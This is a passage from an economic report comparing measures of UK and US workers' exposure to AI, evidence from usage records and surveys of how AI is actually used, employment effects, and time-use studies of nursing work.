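The researchers chose the contexts by their own judgement and gave the six components equal weight. They recalculated θ six times, leaving out one component each time, and no single component dominated the results. This check supports the calculation, but it cannot show that AI will assist people in high-θ jobs and replace people in low-θ ones. Much depends on what a society will accept, which can change. Cazzaniga and colleagues note that medical advice from AI may look attractive in poor countries with few doctors, even if richer countries insist on a physician. They also point out that workers in high-θ jobs can still lose out if they lack the skills to use AI.

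### Why the UK share is lower

The UK has a smaller share of weakly exposed workers than the US, mainly because more of its workers are professionals. According to Pizzinelli and colleagues, professionals make up nearly 30% of UK workers and just above 15% of US workers. The US has somewhat more managers, 14.4% against 10.7%. Together, professionals and managers make up about 40% of the UK workforce and 30% of the US workforce, and almost all of them are in highly exposed occupations. That ten-point gap is more than enough to account for the eight-point difference in the weakly exposed share, which is 33% in the UK and 41% in the US.

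The UK's share of professionals is nearly twice that of the US, which is surprising because both are rich service economies. To compare the countries, the researchers translated American job codes into international ones, which may have put some jobs that the British survey counts as professional into other groups. The UK survey is also from 2022, while the US survey is from 2019. The researchers left out 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, and cite studies finding that the pandemic did not lastingly change the mix of jobs.

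The comparison also assumes that people with the same job title do the same work in both countries. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), a working paper from the Polish research institute IBS, instead used data on what workers in each country do. It found that workers in low-income countries were about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than workers in high-income countries, largely because the same occupation involved different tasks. The UK and the US are much more alike than those groups of countries, so the assumption probably causes a smaller error here, but a difference of a few points is still too small to rely on.

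The weakly exposed group includes labourers, machine operators, farm workers, cleaners and kitchen staff, and is not mainly nurses and hotel staff. In the US, Pizzinelli and colleagues found 49% of men but only 32% of women in weakly exposed occupations, because men do more of the manual work. Education matters even more than sex. Only about 10% of graduates are weakly exposed in most of the six countries they studied, compared with roughly 60% of UK workers who left education after middle school or its equivalent.

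### Two very different counts for the UK

Dwan-O Reilly (2026) used an ILO index in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* and found that 38% of UK workers are exposed. That leaves 62% outside the exposed group, nearly twice the IMF's figure.

The ILO index rates how far generative AI could automate the tasks in an occupation. Dwan-O Reilly, writing for the economics unit of London's city government, sorts occupations into five levels and counts the top four as exposed. In level 4, current AI could automate most tasks. In level 3, exposure is high overall, but some key tasks are much less exposed than others. Even in London, where 46% of workers are exposed, only 6% are in level 4 and 14% in level 3.

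The IMF and ILO counts differ partly because the IMF splits occupations at the median, which always leaves half on each side, whereas the ILO's levels can hold any number of them. The ILO index also treats jobs that involve high-stakes judgement, accountability and dealing with clients as harder to automate, while the IMF measure classes many of the same jobs as highly exposed but with high complementarity. If all UK workers in highly exposed, high-complementarity jobs were counted as not exposed, the IMF's exposed share would fall from 67% to 32%, close to the ILO's 38%. The two sets of jobs surely do not match exactly, but the calculation suggests that much of the gap comes from jobs that AI could assist without taking over. The ILO's 62% is therefore too high an estimate of the share of workers AI could barely help.

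In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) reached a count at the other extreme. Their Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI) is based on the Skills and Employment Surveys, in which British workers rate how important each of up to 44 activities is to their own job. Two people with the same job title can therefore get different scores.

The researchers divided occupations into 25 groups and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro whether AI could cut the time spent on each activity in each group by at least 25%, beyond what existing software already saves. Eloundou and colleagues used a similar question with a 50% threshold. Gemini gave a probability for each possible class rather than choosing one. For a broad activity such as solving problems, it could give a 30% chance that a chatbot alone would be enough, a 30% chance that added software would be needed,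 and a 40% chance of no such saving. The researchers ran the question five times and averaged the answers. They then averaged over each worker's activities, giving more weight to the ones the worker called important and half credit where AI would need extra software or the ability to read images.

In the 2023–24 survey, the average job scored 0.40. About 94% of jobs had at least some exposure, meaning a score of roughly 0.2 or more, but only 13% scored above 0.5 and none was fully exposed. The table shows how much the three UK counts differ.

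| Measure | What counts as the lowest group | Share of UK workers |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Occupations below the median score | 33% |
| ILO | Occupations outside the four exposed levels | 62% |
| GAISI | Jobs with a score below about 0.2 | 6% |

GAISI's lowest group is so small partly because of its lower bar for time savings, and probably also because of its list of activities. Only four of the 44 activities are physical, such as carrying heavy objects or repairing things. Most of the others are things nearly everyone does to some extent, including reading notices, listening to colleagues and organising their time. Suppose a hotel cleaner rates all four physical activities essential (a weight of 1 each) and ten others fairly important (0.5 each). The physical activities then carry 44% of the weight, even if they fill nine tenths of the shift. This method pulls scores towards the middle, and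 four fifths of jobs scored between 0.23 and 0.51.

The evidence supports GAISI's ranking of jobs, but not any particular cutoff between weak and strong exposure. When Henseke and colleagues compared GAISI with workers' own reports of whether they used AI, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 12-percentage-point higher probability of use. Other exposure indices added nothing statistically significant once the model included GAISI.

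### The official US categories

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a classification of jobs by AI exposure on 27 August 2026, to accompany its employment projections. It sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the bureau combined five existing measures rather than rating jobs itself.

Three of the five measures estimate what AI could do: Felten's index, the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and a score by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, much the same question about tasks. The other two are based on records of people using AI. Anthropic matched conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET, and Microsoft did something similar with its Copilot assistant. Neither company could tell whether the person in a conversation worked in the occupation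 the task belongs to.

These scores have different scales, so BLS replaced each one with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower on the same measure. It then took the median of the three ranks for what AI could do and the median of the two ranks for observed use. For example, an occupation with ranks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on the first three measures and 0.02 and 0.08 on the other two has medians of 0.10 and 0.05, which place it near the bottom left corner of a chart of the two medians. BLS used a clustering algorithm, which groups points that lie close together, to divide the occupations into the four categories. Some measures did not cover every occupation, so BLS estimated the missing ranks (211 of 4,155) from the other measures and the occupation's broad group.

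The classification uses two kinds of evidence, so it depends less on raters' guesses than the IMF or ILO counts do. But its five measures are not fully independent, because three of them depend on one set of instructions from 2023. Eisfeldt and colleagues borrowed their method from Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic's measure also relies on the 2023 task ratings. BLS acknowledges that the three theoretical measures describe AI as it was no later than mid-2023, that most of the sources concentrate on language, and that all five treat the parts of a job as independent of one another.

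The bureau also says that the categories do not predict employment, wages, productivity, adoption or the replacement of workers, among other things. AI may still affect an occupation with low exposure. Like the IMF measure, the categories only compare occupations with each other, so some would be "low" even if AI could do much of their work.

BLS does not say in its account of the method how many Americans work in the low category, and the number of occupations in a category is a poor guide to the number of workers. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 206 of the 831 occupations, about a quarter, are in the very high category, but they may employ much more or much less than a quarter of workers. In the IMF figures, for example, the less exposed half of occupations employs 41% of US workers and only 33% of British workers.

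### Where nursing and hospitality jobs fall

The table shows how six occupations rate on the IMF, ILO and GAISI measures. Most entries describe an occupation's wider group, and individual occupations can differ from their group. The GAISI column gives the average score for the skill level that Henseke and colleagues assign to each occupation's group.

| Occupation | IMF | ILO | GAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
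| Registered nurses | Professionals: nearly all highly exposed, with high complementarity | 47th percentile of occupations | 0.47 |
| Care aides | Service and sales workers: more exposed than manual workers, but varied | Hands-on care: less exposed | 0.34 |
| Cooks | Service and sales workers, as above | Physical work: less exposed | 0.34 |
| Waiters | Service and sales workers, as above | Physical work: less exposed | 0.24 |
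| Hotel cleaners | Elementary occupations: weakly exposed | Physical work: less exposed | 0.24 |
| Hotel receptionists | Clerical workers: highly exposed, with low complementarity | Clerical work: most exposed | 0.46 |

The BLS places hotel cleaners in its low-exposure category. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, lists maids and housekeeping cleaners among the bureau's examples, along with firefighters and dental hygienists. Of the six occupations, only cleaners rank at or near the bottom on every measure.

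Registered nursing is not in the lowest group on GAISI. Health professionals belong to the most exposed of its four skill levels, which averages 0.47, slightly above the level that includes receptionists. On the IMF measure, nurses are probably exposed but complementary, because the international job codes class them as professionals, who are almost all highly exposed and rank second only to managers in complementarity. Pizzinelli and colleagues also name critical care nurses as an occupation where errors matter and workers make many decisions, which raises complementarity. This classification is uncertain because surgeons are also professionals but fell below the median in their analysis.

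The ILO index puts nurses a little lower. Singulariki's *Nursing Professionals*, an unofficial web page that tabulates the ILO's 2025 scores, ranks nursing at the 47th percentile of 427 occupations. Since 62% of UK workers are outside the ILO's four exposed levels, nurses may well be too. Nurses can therefore count as exposed on the IMF measure and unexposed on the ILO's. Felten's index counts the listening, reasoning and reading that nurses do, while the ILO index measures how much of their work AI could automate.

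If registered nurses are above the IMF's median, they are not among the 33% or the 41%, so those shares are not evidence about nursing. This matters because nursing, much of which is physical, is a standard example of work that AI hardly affects. Care aides fit that description better because they do more of the washing, lifting and feeding and less of the record-keeping, though even they belong to a varied group on the IMF measure.

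Hotels employ people at both extremes of exposure to AI. Receptionists answer questions, take bookings and handle payments, which is close to what customer-service software already does, while cleaners strip beds and scrub baths. Cooks and waiters are somewhere in between on the IMF measure. An average for the hotel industry would hide these differences, as would describing hospitality as weakly exposed.

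### From a share of workers to a share of work

Readers can fairly conclude from "a third" or "two fifths" that the UK has a larger share of its workers in highly exposed work than the US, and that both have a smaller share in weakly exposed work than most poorer countries. In India, for instance, 74% of workers are below the IMF's line. The index was built for comparisons of this type.

The third of British jobs with low exposure to AI are not necessarily safe. The UK Government notes that hospitality, a sector with relatively low exposure, accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. Taxes, wages and customers' budgets can lead to job losses even where AI plays no part.

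These shares are changing, but the evidence on how is mixed. Henseke and colleagues found that average exposure in Britain rose by 1.8 percentage points between 2017 and 2023–24, almost entirely because occupations that were already more exposed grew. The tasks people did within an occupation hardly changed. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* also finds rising exposure in high-income countries but attributes it to changing tasks within occupations. The two studies use different surveys and measures, which may explain why they disagree on whether the work in a given job is becoming more exposed.

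Robots could change these numbers more abruptly. Cazzaniga and colleagues warn that their framework leaves out the combination of AI with robotics, which would be needed to automate cleaning a hotel room. In two simulated tests that Nordqvist cites, the leading system succeeded in 89.4% of attempts at short object-handling tasks, but the best team in a 2025 competition finished only 12.4% of longer household activities, which also required planning and moving around. Cleaning a room is much more like the household activities, and a real room is harder for a robot than a simulated one.

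The other two thirds of workers have exposed jobs, but those jobs also contain plenty of unexposed work. Overlooking it is the most serious mistake in estimating productivity gains. Henseke and colleagues estimate that a chatbot alone could save at least a quarter of the time on 26% of activities in the average British job, weighted by importance. Extra software or the ability to read images could add another 27%. That leaves 47% of activities unexposed if firms build all the software, and 74% if they build none. Both figures are well above the IMF's 33% because they include the unexposed parts of everybody's job.

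The researchers also convert these figures into a rough time saving. Saving a quarter of the time on 26% of activities would save about 6% of the working week, or about 13% with the added software. The calculation uses an activity's importance as a measure of the hours spent on it, and it assumes savings of exactly 25%, which is only the minimum for an activity to count. It is still more useful for estimating productivity than the number of exposed workers, because it estimates how much time AI might save.

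Weakly exposed workers also make up a smaller share of the wage bill than of the workforce, because exposure rises with pay. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that almost all of the best-paid tenth of UK workers are in highly exposed occupations. If, for illustration, weakly exposed workers earned on average 70% as much as everyone else, the 33% of UK workers who are weakly exposed would receive about 26% of all pay, and the 41% in the US would receive about 33%. Any calculation that weights work by its cost needs the share of pay rather than the share of workers.

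## What records and surveys of AI use show

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, but AI raises productivity only where people use it. Evidence on actual use comes mainly from AI companies' records of conversations and from surveys of workers. Both show little use of AI in hands-on work, but their results for other work often differ.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

Two economists at Anthropic used its records of Claude use to build a measure they call observed exposure. It estimates how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, calculate it in four steps:

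1. **Usage threshold.** They match Claude use from August and November 2025 to O*NET tasks and keep the tasks with enough work-related use.
2. **Feasibility filter.** They drop any task that the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues placed in E0, the class for tasks that a language model would not speed up enough.
3. **Weights.** A task counts in full if people hand it over to Claude entirely, and half if they work through it with Claude.
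4. **Averaging.** They average over the occupation's tasks, weighting each by its share of working time.

The nurse with four tasks in the discussion of task ratings spends 5% of the week writing leaflets and 15% recording vital signs. Suppose many people write such leaflets with Claude's help, but hardly anyone uses it to record vital signs. Assisted use gets half weight, so the nurse's observed exposure is 0.05 × ½, or 0.025, compared with 0.29 on the 2023 score, β. Part of the gap arises because observed exposure weights tasks by hours. If β did the same, it would be only 0.125. The rest arises because people do little of the feasible work with Claude, and because assisted use gets half weight.

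Actual use is well below the level rated feasible, even in the occupations that use Claude most. Under β, 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical work are feasible for a language model, but Anthropic found that Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%.

30% of US workers are in occupations with no coverage, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more than this group, so the group probably receives well under 30% of all pay.

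An occupation can score zero even if some of its workers use AI. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute these zeros to tasks that appeared too rarely in the records to pass the threshold. Dishwashers and short-order cooks would score zero because of the filter alone, since none of their tasks counted as exposed in 2023.

Only 3% of Claude use involved tasks rated E0, so the filter has little effect on most office jobs. It affects hands-on occupations most, because E0 tasks make up most of their work. Observed exposure therefore can't be used to independently confirm that the 2023 ratings were right about the least exposed jobs.

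Massenkoff and McCrory also had to choose the threshold and the weights. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations barely changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

The occupation scores may already be out of date. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the AI does by itself, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use it. Anthropic did not recalculate the scores in that report, but it surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were consistently higher than observed exposure.

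These users are a poor guide to weakly exposed work. About 30% of them had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, while food preparation and serving staff were under-represented. Cooks who use Claude often enough to be in the sample probably also differ from most cooks.

Records of conversations also leave out robots. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on 0.3% of job tasks. They can do little of a nurse's work even under highly controlled conditions.

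### Microsoft's measure from Copilot

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations with Bing Copilot, a public chatbot, in *Working with AI* (2025). They identified the work activities people wanted help with and assessed how successfully and how broadly the AI did them. They combined the results with data on which occupations involve each activity. People most often wanted help with gathering information and writing.

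The Copilot measure is based on how successful the conversations themselves were, so it does not need the 2023 ratings as a filter. An activity can score well even if raters thought AI could not do it, which makes the measure a better check on the ratings than observed exposure is.

It also separates what the user is trying to do from what the AI does. If a cook asks how to clean a fryer, the cook's goal is to clean equipment, and the AI gives advice. This distinction matters for hands-on jobs because AI can help with a physical task without doing any of the physical work. The advice may save the cook a few minutes of searching, but the cook still has to clean the fryer.

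Microsoft matched conversations to broad activities that many occupations share, while Anthropic matched them to tasks that belong to particular occupations. Broad activities are easier to recognise in a conversation, but they make it harder to tell who is asking, because a request to find information could come from a lawyer, a nurse or somebody planning a holiday.

### A survey of what workers do

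Surveys let researchers ask people about their jobs directly, including people who never use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, is based on four rounds of an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The rounds ran from August 2025 to May 2026 and covered nearly 14,000 workers.

Respondents typed in their job title, and software matched it to an occupation. The survey then listed the ten most important activities for that occupation according to O*NET, and respondents ticked an average of 4.7 that they did. Those who used generative AI at work also ticked the activities it regularly helped them with.

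Bick and colleagues turned the answers into two adoption indexes. The first is the share of workers in an occupation who use AI for their job. The second is the share of people doing a given task who use AI for that task.

In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on the same research. The average user's weekly hours of use for work stayed flat from November 2024, so the growth in use came from new users.

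Bick and colleagues describe AI adoption as widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about one in six had rates above 70%. About two in five tasks had rates above 20%, fewer than 3% had rates above 50%, and none reached 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

The rates for work in health care, restaurants and hotels are mostly low.

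| Field | Occupation or task | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Licensed practical nurses | 10.4% |
| Health care | Medical secretaries | 16.8% |
| Health care | Preparing medical documents | 14.6% |
| Health care | Evaluating patients' conditions or treatments | 4.2% |
| Health care | Collecting specimens from patients | 0% |
| Restaurants | Fast food and counter workers | 11.3% |
| Restaurants | Supervisors of kitchen and serving staff | 26.2% |
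| Restaurants | Presenting menus to customers | 0% |
| Hotels and private homes | Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 11.3% |

Licensed practical nurses have less training than registered nurses and do more of the basic care. Registered nurses are not among the ten occupations with the lowest rates, which implies that more than 14.8% of them use AI. The same is true of cooks, although their observed exposure is zero. Some cooks evidently use AI at work, perhaps for menus or orders, but don't use Claude enough to be counted in that measure.

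Language models can clearly help with medical paperwork, unlike drawing blood, yet only about one in seven people who prepare medical documents used AI for that task. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, liability and the consequences of errors limit this use. If so, better models alone may not increase it much.

These figures are for occupations, and industry averages can be quite different. A hospital employs managers and programmers as well as nurses, and a restaurant chain has a head office. Surveys of firms also show lower AI use than surveys of workers. A Census Bureau survey found that fewer than one in five US firms use AI, and Brookings adds that even fewer use it directly to produce goods and services. This is compatible with 45% of workers using AI, because a survey of firms counts a small café as much as a hospital chain, and because some workers use chatbots without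 their employer's knowledge.

### How far to trust the survey

Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound because workers may not notice AI built into other software. A nurse whose records system drafts summaries, for example, may not think of the feature as generative AI. The survey also relies on people remembering what they "regularly" do, and omits tasks outside an occupation's top ten.

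Other errors could push the estimates up. Respondents come from a paid online panel, and people who seldom go online are unlikely to join one. Weighting the sample to match the mix of US occupations does not fix this if the cleaners who join are keener on technology than other cleaners. However, Bick and colleagues found that ChatGPT use in their survey was close to that in a survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. This supports the national average more than the estimate for any single low-paid occupation.

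Some of the samples are also small. The published rankings include any occupation or task with at least 20 observations. If none of 20 respondents who do a task use AI for it, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Estimates closer to 50% are even less precise. In the survey, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, more than four times the rate for hotel cleaners. Bick and colleagues think workers with more freedom in how they do their jobs find uses that exposure scores miss. For laundry workers, a small or unusual sample seems a more likely explanation.

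The survey covers only the US, and British rates may differ. However, Henseke and colleagues also found higher AI use in British jobs that are more exposed to it.

### How well exposure scores predict use

Bick and colleagues compared adoption with six exposure scores. Felten's ability-based index accounted for the most variation in adoption across occupations, at 53%. Webb's patent-based score accounted for 23%, and an older score for machine learning in general accounted for less than 1%.

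The exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues differ in how much credit they give for software built on top of a language model. ζ, which gives full credit, accounted for 50% of the variation in AI use across occupations. β, which gives half credit, accounted for 40%, and α, which gives none, accounted for only 4.5%. The order was the same when Bick and colleagues compared tasks instead of occupations.

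Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle how much credit exposure scores should give for software that hasn't been built, but full credit clearly predicts best which occupations use AI most. The scores could still be too high or too low overall, because a score can rank occupations perfectly and still be twice as high as actual use in all of them.

AI adoption fell furthest below predictions in office work. Based on their ζ score, about 54% of receptionists and information clerks would be expected to use AI, but only 7.6% did. Among medical secretaries, 16.8% used it, compared with a predicted 61%. US statistics count hotel desk clerks separately from other receptionists, so the receptionist figures may not hold for hotels.

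Bick and colleagues explain such gaps by assuming that a worker uses AI for a task when the gain outweighs the obstacles to adopting it. Some obstacles are the same for everyone who does the task, such as rules against entering patients' details into a chatbot. Others depend on the worker, who may not know how to get useful results. Exposure scores estimate the gain and leave out both kinds of obstacle.

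Whether people use AI for a task seems to depend a great deal on the individual worker. Differences between tasks explain only 11% of the variation in AI use. Including differences between workers raises this to 44%, because some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for none. Age, sex, race and education explain little of the difference between workers.

Bick and colleagues suspect that people learn to use AI on one task and then try it on others. Among people who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users did. This may be because enthusiasts started sooner. To account for that, the researchers looked at workers whose other tasks are ones for which many people use AI. They estimated that using AI for 10 percentage points more of a worker's other tasks raises the chance of using it for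 a given task by 5 to 7 percentage points.

That estimate assumes that keen AI users do not choose jobs with many tasks suited to AI, which seems doubtful. When Bick and colleagues compared only people in the same detailed occupation, the estimate fell to about 1 point and became too imprecise to be useful. If learning spreads from task to task, workers should keep using AI for more tasks even if the models do not improve. But learning may spread slowly in jobs like cleaning, which offer few tasks where workers could start using AI.

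### What low adoption does to productivity

Bick and colleagues also give a simple formula for the effect of AI on output:

gain in output = Σ (task's share of work × share of workers using AI for it × gain for those who use it)

Suppose that preparing documents takes up 15% of the work in a hospital job, and that AI lets people do 50% more of it per hour. If everyone used AI, the formula would give a gain of 0.15 × 1 × 0.5, or 7.5%. At the survey's adoption rate of 14.6%, the gain would be 1.1%.

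Even a 7.5% rise in output from full adoption is probably too high an estimate, because a hospital needs more documents only if it treats more patients. The formula for a job whose tasks must all grow together gives a gain of 5.3%.

In weakly exposed work, the tasks that AI can speed up take a small share of the hours, and few of the people who do those tasks use AI. Adoption can rise over time, but the small share of hours limits the gain even if everybody uses it.

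### Why conversation records and surveys disagree

A task can account for a large share of AI conversations because many people do it, because a large share of them use AI for it, or because each use takes several conversations. Conversation records alone can't distinguish between these reasons. They also leave out people who don't use AI, so they can't show what share of nurses or cooks use it.

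Matching conversations to tasks is harder still, because the company usually does not know the user's job. If an economics professor asks for help analysing data, the request belongs under the O*NET task of researching a topic in their field, but a classifier is likely to label it as analysing data, which O*NET assigns to other occupations. In OpenAI's records, 15% of ChatGPT messages were classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of US workers have occupations that list this activity.

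Bick and colleagues calculated each of 332 activities' share of AI use, both in their survey and in the records of three companies. A correlation of 1 would mean two sources agree perfectly.

| Sources compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Survey and Claude | 0.34 |
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 |
| Claude and ChatGPT | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 |

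Some of the disagreement arises because the detailed categories separate similar activities. With only nine broad categories, the correlation between the survey and Claude usage rises to 0.56, and the correlation between Claude and ChatGPT usage rises to 0.94. The correlation between Claude and Copilot usage stays close to zero. The BLS classification takes its evidence on actual use from Claude and Copilot records, so its usage ranks rely on two measures of what people do with AI that are barely correlated.

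Survey respondents saw only the activities that O*NET lists for their occupation, so the survey could hardly have found that half of all AI use is editing or searching. Where the two sources differ, the records probably describe more accurately what people ask AI to do, but the survey is the better source on who uses AI, including how much weakly exposed workers use it.

Each company's records also cover only its own customers. Claude is popular with programmers, which raises the scores of computing jobs. If a hospital buys a note-writing product that runs on another company's model, nurses' use of it won't appear in Claude's records. Low observed exposure in health care may therefore partly reflect the use of other companies' models. The survey could pick up this use, but only if nurses recognise the products as AI.

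### Has exposure predicted employment?

If AI is already replacing workers, employment should have weakened in the more exposed occupations. The strongest evidence of such a decline comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 and rose by 6% to 9% among older workers. In less exposed occupations, such as nursing aides, employment held steady or grew at all ages.

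Interest rates could also explain the fall. They rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and may have hurt hiring most in industries that employ many exposed workers. A study by Iscenko and Millet, described by Brookings, found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. A separate study by Frank and colleagues reached similar results.

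Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether higher interest rates could explain the decline by comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm and time. If higher rates make a firm cut all its hiring equally, the cuts don't affect this comparison. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs still fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. They also found the declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate work, a pattern that interest rates do not obviously explain.

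The test does not fully answer the objection. A firm facing higher interest rates may postpone new software projects but still staff its help desk, which would hurt its junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI. But interest rates alone cannot easily explain why older programmers at the same firms did so much better. AI probably accounts for some of the fall, but the evidence does not show how much.

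National surveys show weaker effects. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear difference in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with zero observed exposure, though they could only have detected a difference of about one percentage point or more. They also found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Young people who don't get these jobs may stay in education or take other work, so they may not be counted as unemployed. According to Brookings, the EIG study found that unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations.

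The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, and Massenkoff and McCrory describe the changes it has found as unremarkable. Brookings also reports that the mix has changed about as fast as it did after commercial computers and the commercial internet arrived, and has not sped up since ChatGPT was released. This makes a large effect on the whole labour market unlikely so far. But workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are such a small group that a fall in their employment would barely change the national mix.

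Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which is unrelated to the Microsoft paper of the same name, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. However, these companies are Anthropic's customers, and Brookings warns that executives would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit that they hired too many people after the pandemic.

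Observed exposure is also slightly correlated with official forecasts. For every 10 percentage points of higher coverage, the BLS projection of an occupation's employment growth to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower, while β alone shows no such relationship. Because this is agreement between two predictions, it isn't evidence of what AI has done.

None of these employment studies measured output. A firm that hires fewer junior staff may be producing as much with fewer people, which would be a productivity gain, or it may be producing less.

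## Evidence from nursing

Researchers have timed nurses' work in detail and have started to test AI tools on hospital wards and in care homes. Their studies come closer to measuring productivity than exposure scores or usage surveys do, because they record how long tasks take. They also help explain why registered nurses get middling exposure scores. Nurses treat, wash and watch over patients, but they also spend hours of each shift working on records and talking to colleagues.

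### What fills a nurse's shift

In *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?* (2026), Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues followed registered nurses through 177 weekday shifts in 13 Italian medical and surgical units. Direct care took 45% of the recorded time. Indirect care, such as preparing medicines, keeping records and handing over to the next shift, took 24%, and organisational work took 10%. The other 21% went mainly on walking around the ward and dealing with interruptions, and about 3% of all time was personal. In the detailed figures, medicines took about 16% of all time, vital signs 9%, and reading and writing records another 9%.

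Nurses in Singapore spent far more time on records. Sumner, Chew and colleagues (2026), in *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care*, observed 48 shifts of about 12 hours in three general wards and timed 27 tasks. Registered nurses handle medicines and instruct junior nurses, while enrolled nurses do most of the bathing, feeding and toileting. The table groups the tasks by kind of work.

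| Kind of work | Registered nurses, day | Registered nurses, night | Enrolled nurses, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on care and procedures | 13% | 17% | 32% |
| Vital signs and watching patients | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| Medicines | 11% | 14% | 1% |
| Talking with patients | 6% | 9% | 8% |
| Coordination, admissions and discharges | 28% | 19% | 18% |
| Reading and writing records | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| Breaks, training and other administration | 15% | 7% | 15% |

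These are shares of total task time, which is longer than the shift because nurses often do two things at once. The figures for enrolled nurses come from only eight shifts, so they are rough.

Some of the gap between 9% in Italy and 26% in Singapore comes from how the studies defined their categories. Ivziku and colleagues timed walking separately, for example, while Sumner and colleagues usually counted the walk to a task as part of the task. *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards*, a study of two Turkish wards, counted only face-to-face contact as direct care and found a share close to the 20% to 25% in some earlier studies. Studies with broader definitions have found up to 54%.

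The work also differs from one hospital to the next. Xia, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover*, analysed software logs from 432 nurses at a St. Louis hospital. The median nurse used the electronic record for 34% of the shift. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted any gap of up to five minutes between clicks as time in the record, and nurses could have been caring for patients during those gaps.

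Nurses on four wards in Wales estimated that documentation took about 80% of their time. Subbe, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals*, report that 90 hours of observation produced similar findings. Doctors on these wards kept their notes in paper folders, and nurses stood in the corridor copying the information into an electronic nursing record. The 80% figure is far above the range found in timed studies, probably because of this arrangement and a loose definition of documentation.

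A quarter of the shift is a reasonable rough estimate for registered nurses in a hospital with electronic records. The share will be less than a tenth on some wards and more than a third on others.

### Which of this work AI can reach

Software cannot wash a patient, change a dressing or help someone to the toilet, and robots can do very little of this work so far. Medicines are the largest item of direct care in both Italy and Singapore. Computers already check barcodes and warn about dangerous combinations, but a nurse still has to fetch the medicine, give it and see how the patient responds.

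Monitors can take some vital signs and send them straight to the record. It is harder to save time on judgement, because nurses rarely exercise it separately from other tasks. If a nurse washing a patient notices that his skin looks worse, she has made a clinical observation, but it would not be counted as one in a time-and-motion study. AI might help her notice more, but washing the patient would still take as long.

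AI can draft a handover or discharge instructions. However, during the day, registered nurses in Singapore spent more than half of their coordination time talking with colleagues in person. Some of that talk passes on facts, and a good summary could replace it. In the rest, people are deciding what to do, which a summary would not do for them.

Record-keeping is the easiest part of nursing to target with AI, but writing is only part of that work. Singapore's registered nurses spent 117 minutes of a day shift entering data and 104 minutes reading. In the St. Louis logs, about 70% of nurses' actions in the record were for finding or reviewing information, and only 6% were for documentation. These percentages are not shares of time, because actions vary in length. Even so, a tool that only takes dictation would probably leave nurses with much of the record-keeping.

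### Speech tools for nurses

The most detailed study of a speech tool for nurses, *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026), tested a phone app called voize in German care homes. A nurse dictates what she has done, the app sorts it into the right parts of the record, and she approves the entry. Observers followed 52 registered nurses in 14 homes for a full morning shift, and 44 of them again about eight weeks after the app was introduced.

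Time spent on documentation fell from 54 minutes per shift to 39. The adjusted reduction was 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 8 to 22), which is 28% of documentation time but only about 3% of an eight-hour shift. Nurses spent less time writing and taking notes, but about two minutes more looking things up and reviewing entries.

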